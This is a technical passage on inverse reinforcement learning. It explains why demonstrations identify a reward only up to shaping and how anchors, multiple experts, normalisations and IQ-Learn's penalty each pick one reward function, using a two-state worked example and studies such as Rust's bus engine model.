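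Some rewards depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself. Suppose that driving on an icy road ends in a skid one time in ten. A reward of 1 for a safe arrival and −9 for a skid averages zero, and so does a reward of zero for both, so the two can't be told apart from logs of driving on that road. If skids became five times as common, the first average would fall to −4 and the second would stay at zero. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a reward of this kind is learned in one environment and used in another, it can be almost arbitrary wherever the transition probabilities differ. The result doesn't apply to a reward that depends only on the state and the action, as in the two-state example.

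### Questions that don't depend on the missing numbers

Some uses of a reward besides comparing policies also don't require the exact function. Skalse and colleagues consider a source of data good enough for a purpose if all the rewards consistent with the data lead to the same result. They work out which changes to the reward preserve objects such as policies, Q-functions and comparisons between trajectories. The table applies their test to a softmax expert with known transitions, discount factor and temperature, whose reward depends only on the state and action.

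| Question | Do all fitting rewards give the same answer? |
|---|---|
| What would a noise-free planner do in the same environment? | Yes |
| How would the expert act there with less noise? | Yes |
| Which of two plans from the same state is better, and by how much? | Yes |
| Which state would the expert rather start in? | No |
| Which of two actions has the higher immediate reward? | Only if both lead to the same distribution of next states |
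| What would the expert do under other transitions or another discount factor? | Not in general |

The log cannot show whether the two-state expert prefers A or B (fourth row), because it does not determine V(A) and V(B). The expert spends five-sevenths of the time in A, but the same policy is soft-optimal with V(A) = 0 and V(B) = 10, where the expert is much better off in B. The reward for moving from A to B is then −10.61, which is so low that the expert seldom makes the move.

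The test also applies to the claim that learning a Q-function recovers more than cloning does. Skalse and colleagues show that a soft Q-function determines the expected reward of every action, whereas the policy determines it only up to shaping. They also show that a calculation can't remove ambiguity about the reward that is present in its input. So if an algorithm takes a policy and the transitions and returns one particular Q-function, something other than the expert's behaviour set the Q-function's level in each state, such as an explicit assumption, a penalty in the objective, or the network's starting weights.

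Comparisons between short pieces of behaviour could supply the information that demonstrations lack. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who picks the better of two pieces with probability given by the softmax formula. With unlimited comparisons of every possible pair, including a single step against no step at all, the answers determine the reward of every possible transition. To find r(A, wait), one would ask the person many times whether waiting once in A is better than taking no step. If the reward were 0.5, the person would say yes 62 per cent of the time. A learner with a fixed log can't ask these questions, so they would have to be included when the data collection is planned.

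### The same reward in two settings

A second set of demonstrations can also supply the missing numbers if the expert was following the same reward with a different discount factor or different transitions. Cao and colleagues show that either change is often enough. Each policy gives an expression for the shared reward in terms of that policy's unknown soft values, and setting the two expressions equal gives |S||A| equations in 2|S| unknowns.

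Suppose that a second expert has the same reward as the first but a discount factor of 0.5, and waits two-thirds of the time in both states. Let d be V(A) − V(B) for the first expert and e the same gap for the second. The two experts must agree on how much better waiting is than moving in A, and on how much better waiting in A is than waiting in B:

log 4 − 0.9 d = log 2 − 0.5 e

log 1.6 + 0.1 d = 0.5 e

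The solution is d = 1.45 and e = 1.23. Setting the reward for waiting in B to zero, which uses up the harmless constant, gives the rest:

| State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | wait | 0.62 |
| A | move | 0.54 |
| B | wait | 0 |
| B | move | −1.31 |

The first expert's log alone does not determine how the total penalty of 1.39 for moving is divided between the states. Adding the second log shows that nearly all of it applies to moves out of B.

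The remaining comparison, between waiting and moving in B, tests the assumption that the two experts share a reward. If they do, then 0.9 d = log 2 + 0.5 e, which holds here because both sides are 1.31. If the second expert had waited only 60 per cent of the time in B, no shared reward would have explained both policies. This test needs the second log, because we could not test the assumption with the first log alone.

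Solving for d involves dividing by the difference between the two discount factors, here 0.4. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the divisor would be 0.01, and small errors in the estimated policies would swamp the true value of d. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the equations may have a unique solution in theory but still be too unstable to use.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the requirement into a test a computer can run. They put the coefficients of the unknown soft values in a matrix with |S||A| rows and 2|S| columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank (its number of linearly independent columns) is 2|S| − 1, which is one less than the number of columns because of that constant.

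The test is simpler when only the discount factor differs. Subtracting each other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacking the results must give a matrix of rank |S| − 1. In the two-state example, the difference has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so its rank is 1, as required. Changing the transitions would also work here. If moves failed half the time in a second environment, the two policies would again determine the reward up to a constant.

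Rolland and colleagues ran the test on 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair passed. In a grid of 100 squares, two experts with the same discount factor were enough when one moved at random 40 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. The test assumes exact transition probabilities. Small errors in them can make a matrix pass when it should fail, so Rolland and colleagues also derive a margin by which an estimated matrix must pass.

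Some rewards cannot be recovered from demonstrations, however many experts are available. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem with an exogenous variable, meaning one that evolves regardless of what the expert does, such as the weather. A taxi driver may hate rain, but no choice of route changes the weather, so a penalty for rain lowers the value of every route equally. Even logs from a hundred cities would not be enough to determine the size of the penalty. In economics, demand, prices and productivity are often exogenous variables.

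This ambiguity may be harmless in a new environment, since the driver can't influence the rain there either. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition, which holds when demonstrations from the new environment would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further. Any reward that fits the original experts then gives the optimal policy in the new environment. In a grid with wind, demonstrations from four experts who had faced different winds did not identify the reward, but the recovered reward still produced the optimal policy under a wind distribution that none of them had faced.

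The weak point is the assumption that both experts share a reward. It is hard to find two people with identical tastes but different, known discount factors. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one expert through a change in the environment, which is more plausible if the change is sudden and the expert has time to adapt. A new toll or a closed bridge might work, if it doesn't also change what drivers want.

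A deadline can have the same effect within a single environment. Suppose the two-state problem ends after two decisions and nothing of value happens afterwards. The last decision affects only the immediate reward, so the expert's choices there directly show the difference between the two rewards in each state. At the first decision, the choices also reflect the value of being in A or B with one step left. Subtracting the effect of the immediate rewards gives the gap between those values, which determines the whole reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues, extending a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues, give general conditions for this to work. The reward must stay the same until the end, the value of the final state must be known, and the policy must be estimated separately at each step.

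### Linear, sparse and low-rank rewards

The other way to narrow the set is to assume that the reward has a simple form, most commonly a weighted sum of known features such as minutes, tolls and left turns. The expert's choices then need to determine only the weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a change in the weights cannot be detected from those choices exactly when it changes the reward by a shaping term, apart from changes on pairs with probability zero. If no combination of the features has that form, one expert is enough to determine the weights.

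Suppose the two-state reward consists only of a bonus for being in A and a fixed penalty for each move. No combination of these is a shaping term, so the first expert's log determines both. The penalty is the same in each state, so the total of 1.39 divides equally into 0.69 per move. The remaining equation gives a bonus of 0.55.

This reward differs from the one obtained from the two discount factors, where the penalty for moving was 0.08 in A and 1.31 in B. Both rewards reproduce the first expert's policy exactly. The two-feature model fits perfectly because it has two weights and the log supplies only two numbers, so the fit is no evidence for the model. With more states and few features, the log supplies more numbers than the model has weights, and a bad choice of features can show up as a poor fit. For instance, a reward that depends on the state alone would make both moving penalties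 zero, which is ruled out even here because the two penalties must total 1.39.

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features can also make it identifiable when an exogenous variable would otherwise prevent this. Rolland and colleagues studied a standard model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently of its choices. With 400 states, full identification from two experts would require a rank of 799, but the actual rank was 552. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three items: output, existing capital after depreciation, and new investment. Under that assumption, the two experts determined the weights exactly, including the constant. This result relied heavily on the assumption, which excluded any reward that depends on productivity except through output.

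In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) consider rewards that change over time. The ambiguity is worse for these rewards because one number per state is undetermined at every step. They look for the reward that changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the recorded period, extending each interval for as long as a single constant reward can explain the policy throughout it, then starting a new one. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes and runs in polynomial time.

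Shehab and colleagues' second assumption is that the reward at every step is a mixture of a few unknown features. A matrix whose columns are the rewards at successive steps therefore has low rank. Minimising rank exactly is hard in general, so they replace it with a convex problem that standard software can solve. In several grid environments, the rewards they recovered were easier to interpret than those from existing methods and transferred better.

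Choosing the simplest reward is reasonable if the expert's preferences really are stable or depend on only a few things. The choice isn't always unique, since several rewards with the same number of changes may fit the demonstrations, and the algorithm then picks one of them. If the researcher instead treats the reward of one "anchor" action as known in every state, this always fixes the one number per state that the demonstrations leave undetermined. The assumed rewards are compatible with any softmax policy, so the log can never be used to test them.

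## Recovering the reward in two steps: estimate the policy, then solve for values

After choosing an anchor action, a researcher recovers the reward in two steps. The first is behavioural cloning, which estimates the expert's action probabilities. The second combines these probabilities with the recorded transitions and the anchor's known reward to find the value of every state. The other rewards then follow by arithmetic. The best-known example of an anchor comes from Rust's study of bus engines.

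### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Rust obtained Zurcher's maintenance records for 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985. On average, Zurcher replaced an engine after 68 months and 216,000 miles, but the mileage varied widely. The state in Rust's model is the mileage x since the last replacement, divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. Each month Zurcher either keeps the engine, at an operating cost c(x) that includes the goodwill lost through breakdowns, or replaces it at a cost RC, which resets the mileage to zero.

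Replacement works as an anchor because its cost, RC, is the same at every mileage. Kang describes this cost as part of the model's specification, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* describes it as set to zero, but Rust estimated it from Zurcher's choices. He could do this because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the choices unchanged. If we set the reward for replacement to zero, the reward for keeping an engine is RC − c(x). Rust assumed that c(0) = 0, so for a new engine this reward is RC. The important assumption is that RC doesn't depend on mileage. If worn engines fetched less as scrap, the estimated operating costs would wrongly include the difference.

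Rust's main analysis used 104 of the buses and 8,156 monthly observations. These included only 60 replacements, none before 121,300 miles, so counting replacements can't show how likely Zurcher was to replace an engine at 20,000 miles. Rust therefore assumed a simple formula for c(x), such as a straight line. A program started with a guess for the slope and RC, solved the soft Bellman equation, computed the probability of Zurcher's actual decisions, and adjusted the guess to raise that probability. Rust called this the nested fixed-point algorithm. With the full records, each guess took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

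The estimates are in units of noise, but Zurcher also supplied the actual replacement costs, which allow a conversion into dollars. A replacement cost $9,499 for buses from 1979 or later and $7,513 for those from 1975. Rust's estimates therefore imply that each extra 5,000 miles added $3.91 to the monthly operating cost of the newer buses and $1.71 to that of the 1975 buses. The faster rise in the newer buses' operating costs would explain why Zurcher replaced their engines 57,600 miles earlier on average, even though each replacement cost about 25 per cent more.

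An anchor determines the reward only for a given discount factor. With a linear cost function, the estimated slope was 27 times as high for γ = 0 as for γ = 0.9999, because a manager who ignores the future replaces an engine only when this month's costs justify it. The model with γ = 0.9999 fitted better, with a log-likelihood of −300.3 against −306.6. But when Rust allowed c(x) to be any function, both discount factors gave the same log-likelihood, −261.6. The evidence that Zurcher looked ahead therefore depends on the assumed shape of the cost function.

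It is also weaker than it first appeared. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, reprocessed the raw data and found two types of error in the original analysis. Correcting them raised the p-value for the test of γ = 0 from 0.053 to 0.078.

### From choice probabilities to values

In 1993, Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid solving the soft Bellman equation again for every guess. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula for any action a and for the anchor action a₀, and subtracting, gives

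Q(s,a) − Q(s,a₀) = log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)

Economists call this step Hotz–Miller inversion. Cloning supplies the right-hand side, so the only Q-value still missing in each state is the anchor's.

Two equations contain that missing value. The softmax formula gives Q(s,a₀) = V(s) + log π(a₀|s). If the anchor's reward is zero, the soft Bellman equation gives Q(s,a₀) = γ E[V(s') | s, a₀]. Combining them leaves an equation in V alone:

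V(s) = γ E[V(s') | s, a₀] − log π(a₀|s)

A known non-zero reward for the anchor, g(s), would be an extra term on the right. The equation contains no unknown rewards and no log-sum-exp, so in a finite problem it is just a set of linear equations, one for each state. Kang proves that it has exactly one bounded solution, provided that the anchor's probability never gets arbitrarily close to zero. The rest follows directly:

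Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s)

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s') | s, a]

The term −log π(a₀|s) equals V(s) − Q(s,a₀), which is how much the expert gains from having alternatives to the anchor action. It is large when the expert rarely takes the anchor action. V(s) is the discounted sum of these gains along the path the process would follow if the expert always took the anchor action.

When there are too many states for a table, a researcher can also compute V by simulating many such paths from s and averaging the discounted sums. Kang warns that every simulated action must be the anchor, because drawing actions from the expert's policy would solve a different equation. The simulation also needs estimated transition probabilities, and errors in these build up along each path. Hotz and Miller's method avoids the computation of the nested fixed-point algorithm but depends more heavily on a good model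 of the transitions.

### The example with waiting as the anchor

Suppose that waiting earns nothing in either state of the two-state example. Waiting in a state leads back to the same state, so each equation has only one unknown:

V(A) = 0.9 V(A) − log 0.8, which gives V(A) = 0.223 / 0.1 = 2.23

V(B) = 0.9 V(B) − log 0.5, which gives V(B) = 0.693 / 0.1 = 6.93

The rewards for moving are then −1.61 + 2.23 − 0.9 × 6.93 = −5.62 in A and −0.69 + 6.93 − 0.9 × 2.23 = 4.23 in B.

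As the shaping theorem requires, this reward differs from log π by a shaping term, with c = V:

| State | Action | log π | V(s) − 0.9 V(s') | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wait | −0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| A | move | −1.61 | −4.01 | −5.62 |
| B | wait | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| B | move | −0.69 | 4.92 | 4.23 |

Under this reward, the expert is better off in B than in A. In B, the expert can leave for a reward of 4.23 or wait and keep that option, and the two choices are equally good. In A, the expert can move to B for a reward of −5.62, but the round trip has a negative discounted return of −5.62 + 0.9 × 4.23 = −1.81.

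These reward estimates are much less precise than the cloned policy, because dividing by 1 − γ makes any error in log π(wait|s) ten times as large in V(s). With the log of 7,000 transitions, the standard errors of the log-probabilities would be at most 0.03, but those of the two rewards for moving would be 0.22 in A and 0.25 in B.

### Neural networks and airline routes

Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020) adapted the procedure to problems with continuous states in *Deep PQR*. Their method, DeepPQR, estimates the policy, the Q-function and the reward in that order. For the policy they used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a policy against a classifier that learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. They kept only the policy from this step, so behavioural cloning could replace adversarial inverse reinforcement learning.

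The second step trains a neural network to predict the anchor action's Q-value from the state, using only the recorded transitions in which the expert took that action. In each round, the target is the anchor's known reward plus γ times the current estimate of V(s'), which is the network's prediction at s' minus log π(a₀|s'). Hotz–Miller inversion then gives the Q-values of the other actions. The third step trains another network to predict the expected V(s') for every state and action. The reward is Q minus γ times this expected value.

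Geng and colleagues applied DeepPQR to 11 airlines deciding whether to serve each of 1,770 US city-pair markets. They used not entering a market as the anchor, with a reward of zero, and trained the model on data from 2013 and 2014 with γ = 0.95. DeepPQR predicted the airlines' decisions in January 2015 better than a model with a linear reward. American Airlines' five most rewarding markets all involved Dallas, its largest hub, which is plausible because a hub lowers the cost of serving connecting routes.

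Geng and colleagues then raised the number of non-stop competitors in each market from five to nine. Most airlines became less likely to enter, but American became more likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that an unobserved factor attracts American and its competitors to the same markets. An anchor doesn't remove this kind of confounding.

The anchor is also questionable. The model's states include whether an airline already flies a route, so "not entering" covers both dropping an existing route and staying out of a new one. Dropping a route may cost money or free up aircraft for use elsewhere, and setting the reward for "not entering" to zero shifts any such effect into the estimated rewards for flying.

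### Fixing an average instead of one action

Sometimes no action has a known reward, or the expert rarely takes the one that does. With continuous actions, the expert may never repeat exactly the same action. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore allow the researcher to fix a weighted average of the rewards in each state:

Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s)

A statewise affine normalisation requires the weighted sum of the rewards in each state to equal a target g(s). The researcher chooses the target and the weights μ(a|s), which sum to one in each state. Putting all the weight on one action gives an ordinary anchor, which fixes that action's reward at g(s), and the anchor action can differ from state to state. Equal weights with g = 0 make the rewards in each state sum to zero.

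To see why this is enough, start from log π, which already fits the data, and look for the shaping function c that makes the average come out right. Averaging log π(a|s) + c(s) − γ E[c(s')] over the actions with weights μ and setting the result equal to g(s) gives

c(s) = g(s) − Σₐ μ(a|s) log π(a|s) + γ E[c(s')]

where the expectation assumes that actions follow μ. This is the ordinary Bellman equation for the value of following μ when the reward is g − log π. Finding c is therefore a policy-evaluation problem, for which reinforcement learning has many existing methods. Van der Laan and colleagues call the resulting procedure GenPQR:

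1. Clone the expert's policy and take its logarithm.
2. Estimate the Q-function of the policy μ, using log π(a|s) − g(s) as the reward. Start with Q = 0. In each round, compute the target log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σₐ' μ(a'|s') Q(s',a') for every recorded transition, and fit a new Q to these targets by regression on the state and action.
3. Set r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σₐ' μ(a'|s) Q(s,a') + g(s).

The second step, fitted Q-evaluation, is simpler than Q-learning because μ is fixed and there is no search for a better policy. The Q-function it produces is not the expert's soft Q-function, but the soft Q-function can be computed from it. The expert's soft value V(s) is minus the μ-weighted average of this Q in state s, and adding log π(a|s) to V(s) gives the soft Q-value.

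In the two-state example, if μ always waits and g = 0, the reward for moving from A is −5.62. This is the value of moving to B and waiting there forever minus the value of waiting in A forever, the two plans compared in the previous section.

After one round, the estimate of this reward is only −1.39, the difference between the two log-probabilities. It reaches −3.59 after eight rounds and −5.59 after fifty, so stopping early gives an estimate closer to the one for an expert who cares little about the future.

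Cloning does not depend on μ or g, so changing the normalisation requires repeating only the second and third steps. A researcher who has a reward from another inverse method can also compute its soft-optimal policy and apply the same GenPQR steps to find the equivalent reward under a different normalisation.

### How errors in the two steps add up

Van der Laan and colleagues prove a bound on the root-mean-square error of the recovered reward over the states and actions in the log. The bound has two parts, the error from Q-evaluation and the error in the cloned log-probabilities, and the second is multiplied by a factor that grows like 1/(1 − γ).

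Poor coverage makes the bound larger. One measure of coverage is the ratio of μ's probability of taking an action to the expert's. If μ always takes an action that the expert takes 1 per cent of the time, the ratio is 100. Other measures compare the states in the log with those that μ would visit in the long run. If μ is the expert's policy and the states in the log follow that policy's long-run distribution, coverage does not make the bound larger.

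Rare actions loosen the bound further. With suitable regression models, both parts of the error shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. But if the regression model can't represent the targets, some error remains no matter how much data there is.

### Tests with a known reward

Van der Laan and colleagues tested GenPQR on the simulated five-action expert mentioned earlier, in an environment adapted from Geng and colleagues. The state is continuous and five-dimensional, each action shifts it by a fixed amount, and γ is 0.9. Each trajectory has ten steps. They gave DeepPQR and GenPQR the same estimated policy and used the action known to have zero reward as the anchor for both. The table shows the mean squared error against the true reward on new states, averaged over 100 random seeds.

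| Trajectories | Transitions with the anchor action | DeepPQR error | GenPQR error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 6,280 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage is largest when anchor transitions are scarce. DeepPQR learns the anchor's Q-value from those transitions alone, whereas GenPQR fits one Q-function to every transition. Van der Laan and colleagues kept 2,500 trajectories but raised the number of actions from five to 40, which cut the anchor transitions from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's was below 0.5.

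Another experiment, with 1,000 trajectories, varied both steps. GenPQR's error was 0.37 when the policy came from behavioural cloning, the simpler method, and 0.63 when it came from adversarial training. Changing the regression model in the second step made a bigger difference. With the same cloned policy, replacing the neural network with boosted decision trees raised the error to 1.07.

These results favour GenPQR for estimating the reward in an environment where the softmax model, the discount factor and the anchor's reward are all correct. They don't show how often those assumptions hold for real experts.

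In the most interesting test, which needed no anchor action, van der Laan and colleagues simulated 20 actions and two separate datasets. One was an ordinary log of 2,500 trajectories without rewards. The other recorded states and noisy rewards, but not the actions that produced them. A hospital might have similar data if one database contained treatment decisions and another contained only patients' conditions and outcomes.

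Neither dataset alone determines the reward of each action. The first gives the expert's policy, and the second gives the average reward that policy earns in each state. Together they provide a normalisation, with μ equal to the expert's policy and g equal to the average reward. With 100 trajectories of outcome data, the error was 0.45, about the same as GenPQR's 0.44 with the correct anchor. With 5,000 trajectories, the error fell to 0.21 and was lower than with the anchor for all 100 seeds. DeepPQR's error was 2.25.

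Coverage probably explains why an estimated average works better than a known anchor reward. The log covers the expert's own policy as well as it can cover any policy, while with 20 actions the anchor accounts for only a small part of the log. When van der Laan and colleagues supplied the true policy and the true average reward, the error fell to 0.10, so more than half of the remaining error came from estimating those two quantities.

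Real outcome data would raise two further difficulties. A patient's recovery may be only part of what the physician cares about. Outcomes are also measured in their own units, such as years of life, so combining them with log π requires knowing the temperature.

### Choosing a normalisation

The next table shows four normalisations of the two-state example. The last column gives the factor by which the bound multiplies errors in the cloned log-probabilities.

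| What equals zero in each state | r(A, wait) | r(A, move) | r(B, wait) | r(B, move) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for waiting | 0 | −5.62 | 0 | 4.23 | 19 |
| Reward for moving | 0.95 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 73 |
| Plain average of the two | 0.59 | −0.59 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 37 |
| Average weighted by the expert's policy | 0.32 | −1.30 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 10 |

All four rewards reproduce the expert's policy exactly. The last is the easiest to estimate, but it assumes that the expert earns the same average reward in A as in B, which would be false if one of them were a nicer place to be. Ease of estimation is a reason to choose between normalisations only when they are about equally credible.

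An action that does nothing is often the most credible anchor, because its reward may really be the same in every state. The exact value of that reward matters less, since an error that is the same in every state only adds a constant to all the rewards.

Errors that differ between states do much more harm. Suppose that waiting in A has a reward of 0 but waiting in B has a reward of -0.5, perhaps because of a parking fee. V(B) is then 1.93 instead of 6.93, and the true rewards for moving are -1.12 from A and -0.77 from B. A researcher who assumed that waiting had a reward of 0 in both states would report -5.62 and 4.23. The error of 0.5 in one assumed reward changes the estimated reward for moving from B by 5 and reverses its sign, because the fee would recur at every step spent waiting in B.

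Kang calls the anchor assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction". Any softmax policy is consistent with it, but if the assumption is false for the expert's actual reward, the recovered reward will be wrong. Geng and colleagues tested this by simulating an expert whose reward depended mainly on the state, then treating the reward of a randomly chosen action as zero. DeepPQR recovered the reward less accurately than a method designed for rewards that depend only on the state.

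If the anchor's reward is zero, a wrong temperature only rescales the recovered rewards, so Geng and colleagues can correct the scale if they know the average reward in the log. This correction doesn't work for a wrong discount factor. When they ran DeepPQR with γ = 0.9 on simulated experts whose true discount factors were 0, 0.5 and 0.9, its error was larger the further the true value was from 0.9.

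When several normalisations are plausible, a researcher can compute the reward under each from the same cloned policy and check which conclusions hold under all of them. In the two-state example, moving from A has a lower reward than waiting there under all four normalisations in the table. At B, moving has the higher reward in the first and last rows, and waiting has the higher reward in the other two.

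## Learning the Q-function directly: IQ-Learn and related methods

IQ-Learn trains one network with one loss, and the researcher doesn't have to choose an anchor action or any other normalisation. The demonstrations still leave one number per state undetermined, so some part of the loss must determine it. The loss is derived from an optimisation problem over a reward and a policy.

### The max-min problem

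The problem is to find a reward under which the expert does well and every other policy does worse. In the form that Ho and Ermon gave it in 2016, it is

max over r, min over π: E_ρE[r(s,a)] − E_ρ[r(s,a)] − H(π) − ψ(r)

Here ρE is the expert's occupancy measure, ρ is the occupancy measure of the candidate policy π, H(π) is that policy's average entropy under ρ, and ψ is a convex penalty on the reward. For a given reward, the inner minimisation is soft reinforcement learning, because π maximises reward plus entropy. The outer maximisation raises the reward for state-action pairs the expert visits and lowers it for those the candidate visits.

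Without the penalty, every reward that fits the expert would be a solution. So the penalty is already choosing between rewards at this stage.

Solving the problem as written takes a lot of computation, since each candidate reward requires a full round of reinforcement learning. Adversarial methods save time by alternating between updating the reward and updating the policy, but their training is often unstable, and most of them require running the policy in the environment.

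### From two unknowns to one

Garg and colleagues reduce the problem to a search over Q in three steps.

IQ-Learn and related methods first replace the reward with a Q-function. For a fixed policy π, V^π(s) is the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) over the policy's actions, and the reward is r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V^π(s')]. Each reward then corresponds to exactly one Q, so searching over Q-functions is equivalent to searching over rewards.

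The next step removes the candidate's occupancy measure. Substituting for r gives

E_ρ[r(s,a)] + H(π) = E_ρ[V^π(s) − γ V^π(s')] = (1 − γ) E[V^π(s₀)]

where s₀ is the starting state. The second equality holds because the discounted differences cancel along a trajectory, leaving only the value at the start. The learner therefore doesn't need to know where the candidate policy would go, which is what makes an offline version possible.

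Finally, for a fixed Q the best policy is the softmax of Q, and V^π becomes the soft value V. Only Q is left:

J(Q) = E_ρE[r_Q(s,a)] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] − ψ(r_Q), with r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')]

Garg and colleagues prove that J is concave in Q if the penalty is an average over the expert's data and the reward minus its penalty is a concave function that never decreases. With the squared penalty they mostly use, r²/(4α), this condition holds only for rewards below 2α. Above that, J may not be concave, but the solution never lies there and is still unique. The guarantee applies to a table of Q-values but not to gradient descent on a neural network, because the network's output isn't linear in its weights.

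### The choice of penalty

Each penalty makes the policy minimise a different distance between its occupancy measure and the expert's, minus its entropy.

| Desired property of the reward | Penalty | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Stays between −R and R | None inside the range, infinite outside | 2R × total variation |
| Changes gradually between similar pairs | None if the slope is at most K, infinite otherwise | K × Wasserstein-1 |
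| Small on the expert's data | Average of r²/(4α) | α × χ² |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two measures assign to the same set of state-action pairs. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one measure into the other. The χ² divergence averages the squared relative difference, (ρ/ρE − 1)², over the expert's data. A larger α means a weaker penalty, except in one table in the paper, where it means a stronger one.

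The squared penalty is the easiest to implement, and it also has an informative solution. Setting the derivative with respect to the reward to zero gives

r(s,a) = 2α (1 − ρ(s,a)/ρE(s,a))

The recovered reward is positive for state-action pairs the learner visits less often than the expert and negative for those it visits more often. The mismatch never fully disappears, because the entropy bonus pushes the learner away from the expert's behaviour and the reward has to offset that push.

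### An offline algorithm

The starting-state term can cause trouble in practice. Garg and colleagues found that a network overfits if it sees V only at the starting states, so they estimate the term from the whole log, using the fact that (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] also equals the average of V(s) − γ V(s') over the expert's transitions. With the squared penalty, the quantity to minimise becomes

loss(Q) = −E[Q(s,a) − V(s)] + (1/4α) E[(Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')])²]

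where the outer averages run over the log. For a finite set of actions, the algorithm is short:

1. Build a network that takes a state and outputs one Q-value per action.
2. Draw a batch of transitions (s, a, s') from the log.
3. Compute V(s) and V(s') as the log of the sum of exp Q over the actions. If s' ends the episode, set V(s') to zero.
4. Compute the implied reward, r = Q(s,a) − γ V(s').
5. Average −(Q(s,a) − V(s)) + r²/(4α) over the batch and take a gradient step to reduce it. Gradients flow through both soft values.
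6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the loss settles.
7. Read off the policy as the softmax of Q and the reward of each transition as Q(s,a) − γ V(s').

Averaging Q(s,a) − γV(s') over the next states s' gives the reward r(s,a). Computing this average for a state-action pair that isn't in the log requires a model of the transitions. When IQ-Learn computes the squared penalty on the reward, it uses a single recorded s' instead of the average, which biases the penalty when transitions are random.

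For their offline tests, Garg and colleagues used two hidden layers of 64 units, batches of 32 transitions and a learning rate of 0.0001. They set the temperature to 0.01, so the soft value in step 3 is 0.01 times the log of the sum of exp(Q/0.01).

With continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, the learner cannot compute the sum in V exactly, so it trains a separate policy network alongside Q. It alternates between two steps. In one, it improves Q with the policy fixed, using Q(s',a') − log π(a'|s') for a sampled action a' as an estimate of V(s'). In the other, it moves the policy towards the softmax of Q. Garg and colleagues avoid updating the policy by following the gradient of J, because this can lead away from the softmax when rewards are above 2α.

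IQ-Learn also has a variant for rewards that depend only on the state. It replaces the expert's actions in the loss with the learner's own, so it can learn from recordings that show only states. It would not suit the two-state expert, whose choices rule out a reward that depends only on the state.

### Cloning plus a penalty

The first term of the offline loss is exactly the behavioural cloning loss, because Q(s,a) − V(s) is the log-probability of the action under the softmax policy. Without the penalty, the algorithm trains an ordinary classifier with the Q-values as its logits.

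Kang shows that the same is true of the original objective. Adding any function c(s) to the Q-values raises the expert's average reward by the average of c(s) − γ c(s'), which equals (1 − γ) E[c(s₀)]. The starting-state term falls by the same amount, so the likelihood part of IQ-Learn has the same value for rewards that differ only by potential shaping.

The penalty on large rewards is the only part of IQ-Learn's objective that can choose among reward functions that fit the demonstrations equally well. It is also the only part that uses the next states, so everything IQ-Learn adds to behavioural cloning comes from a preference for small rewards. Kang calls the resulting choice "a penalty preference rather than statistical identification of the ground-truth reward".

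The connection to offline reinforcement learning makes this preference easier to see. Conservative Q-Learning is a method for learning from logs that contain rewards. Garg and colleagues point out that its loss is the same as theirs when every reward is set to zero. The squared term penalises Q for departing from the soft Bellman equation with zero reward.

Setting γ to zero removes the next states from the loss, which becomes the behavioural cloning loss plus a penalty on the size of the logits. When this penalty is very weak, it makes the expert's average reward zero in each state.

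### The two-state example

Suppose that α is very large. The cloning term then determines the policy, which waits with probability 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B, and the penalty only has to choose among the rewards that fit. As before, those rewards are log π(a|s) + c(s) − γ c(s'), so the task is an ordinary least-squares problem in c(A) and c(B). With the log's shares of 4/7, 1/7, 1/7 and 1/7 as weights, it is to minimise

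4(−0.22 + 0.1 c(A))² + (−1.61 + c(A) − 0.9 c(B))² + (−0.69 + 0.1 c(B))² + (−0.69 + c(B) − 0.9 c(A))²

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

1.85 c(A) − 1.80 c(B) = 1.075

−1.80 c(A) + 1.82 c(B) = −0.686

The solution is c(A) = 5.68 and c(B) = 5.24, which are also the soft values. The next table compares the resulting reward with log π and with the previous section's reward, calculated with waiting as the anchor.

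| State | Action | log π | Waiting earns zero | Smallest squared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wait | −0.22 | 0 | 0.34 |
| A | move | −1.61 | −5.62 | −0.65 |
| B | wait | −0.69 | 0 | −0.17 |
| B | move | −0.69 | 4.23 | −0.56 |
| | Average squared reward in the log | 0.54 | 7.06 | 0.18 |

All three reward functions produce the same behaviour, but the reward for moving from B is 4.23 when the reward for waiting is fixed at zero and −0.56 when the penalty is used to select the reward function. If waiting really earned the expert nothing, IQ-Learn would get the sign of the reward for moving from B wrong, however much data it had.

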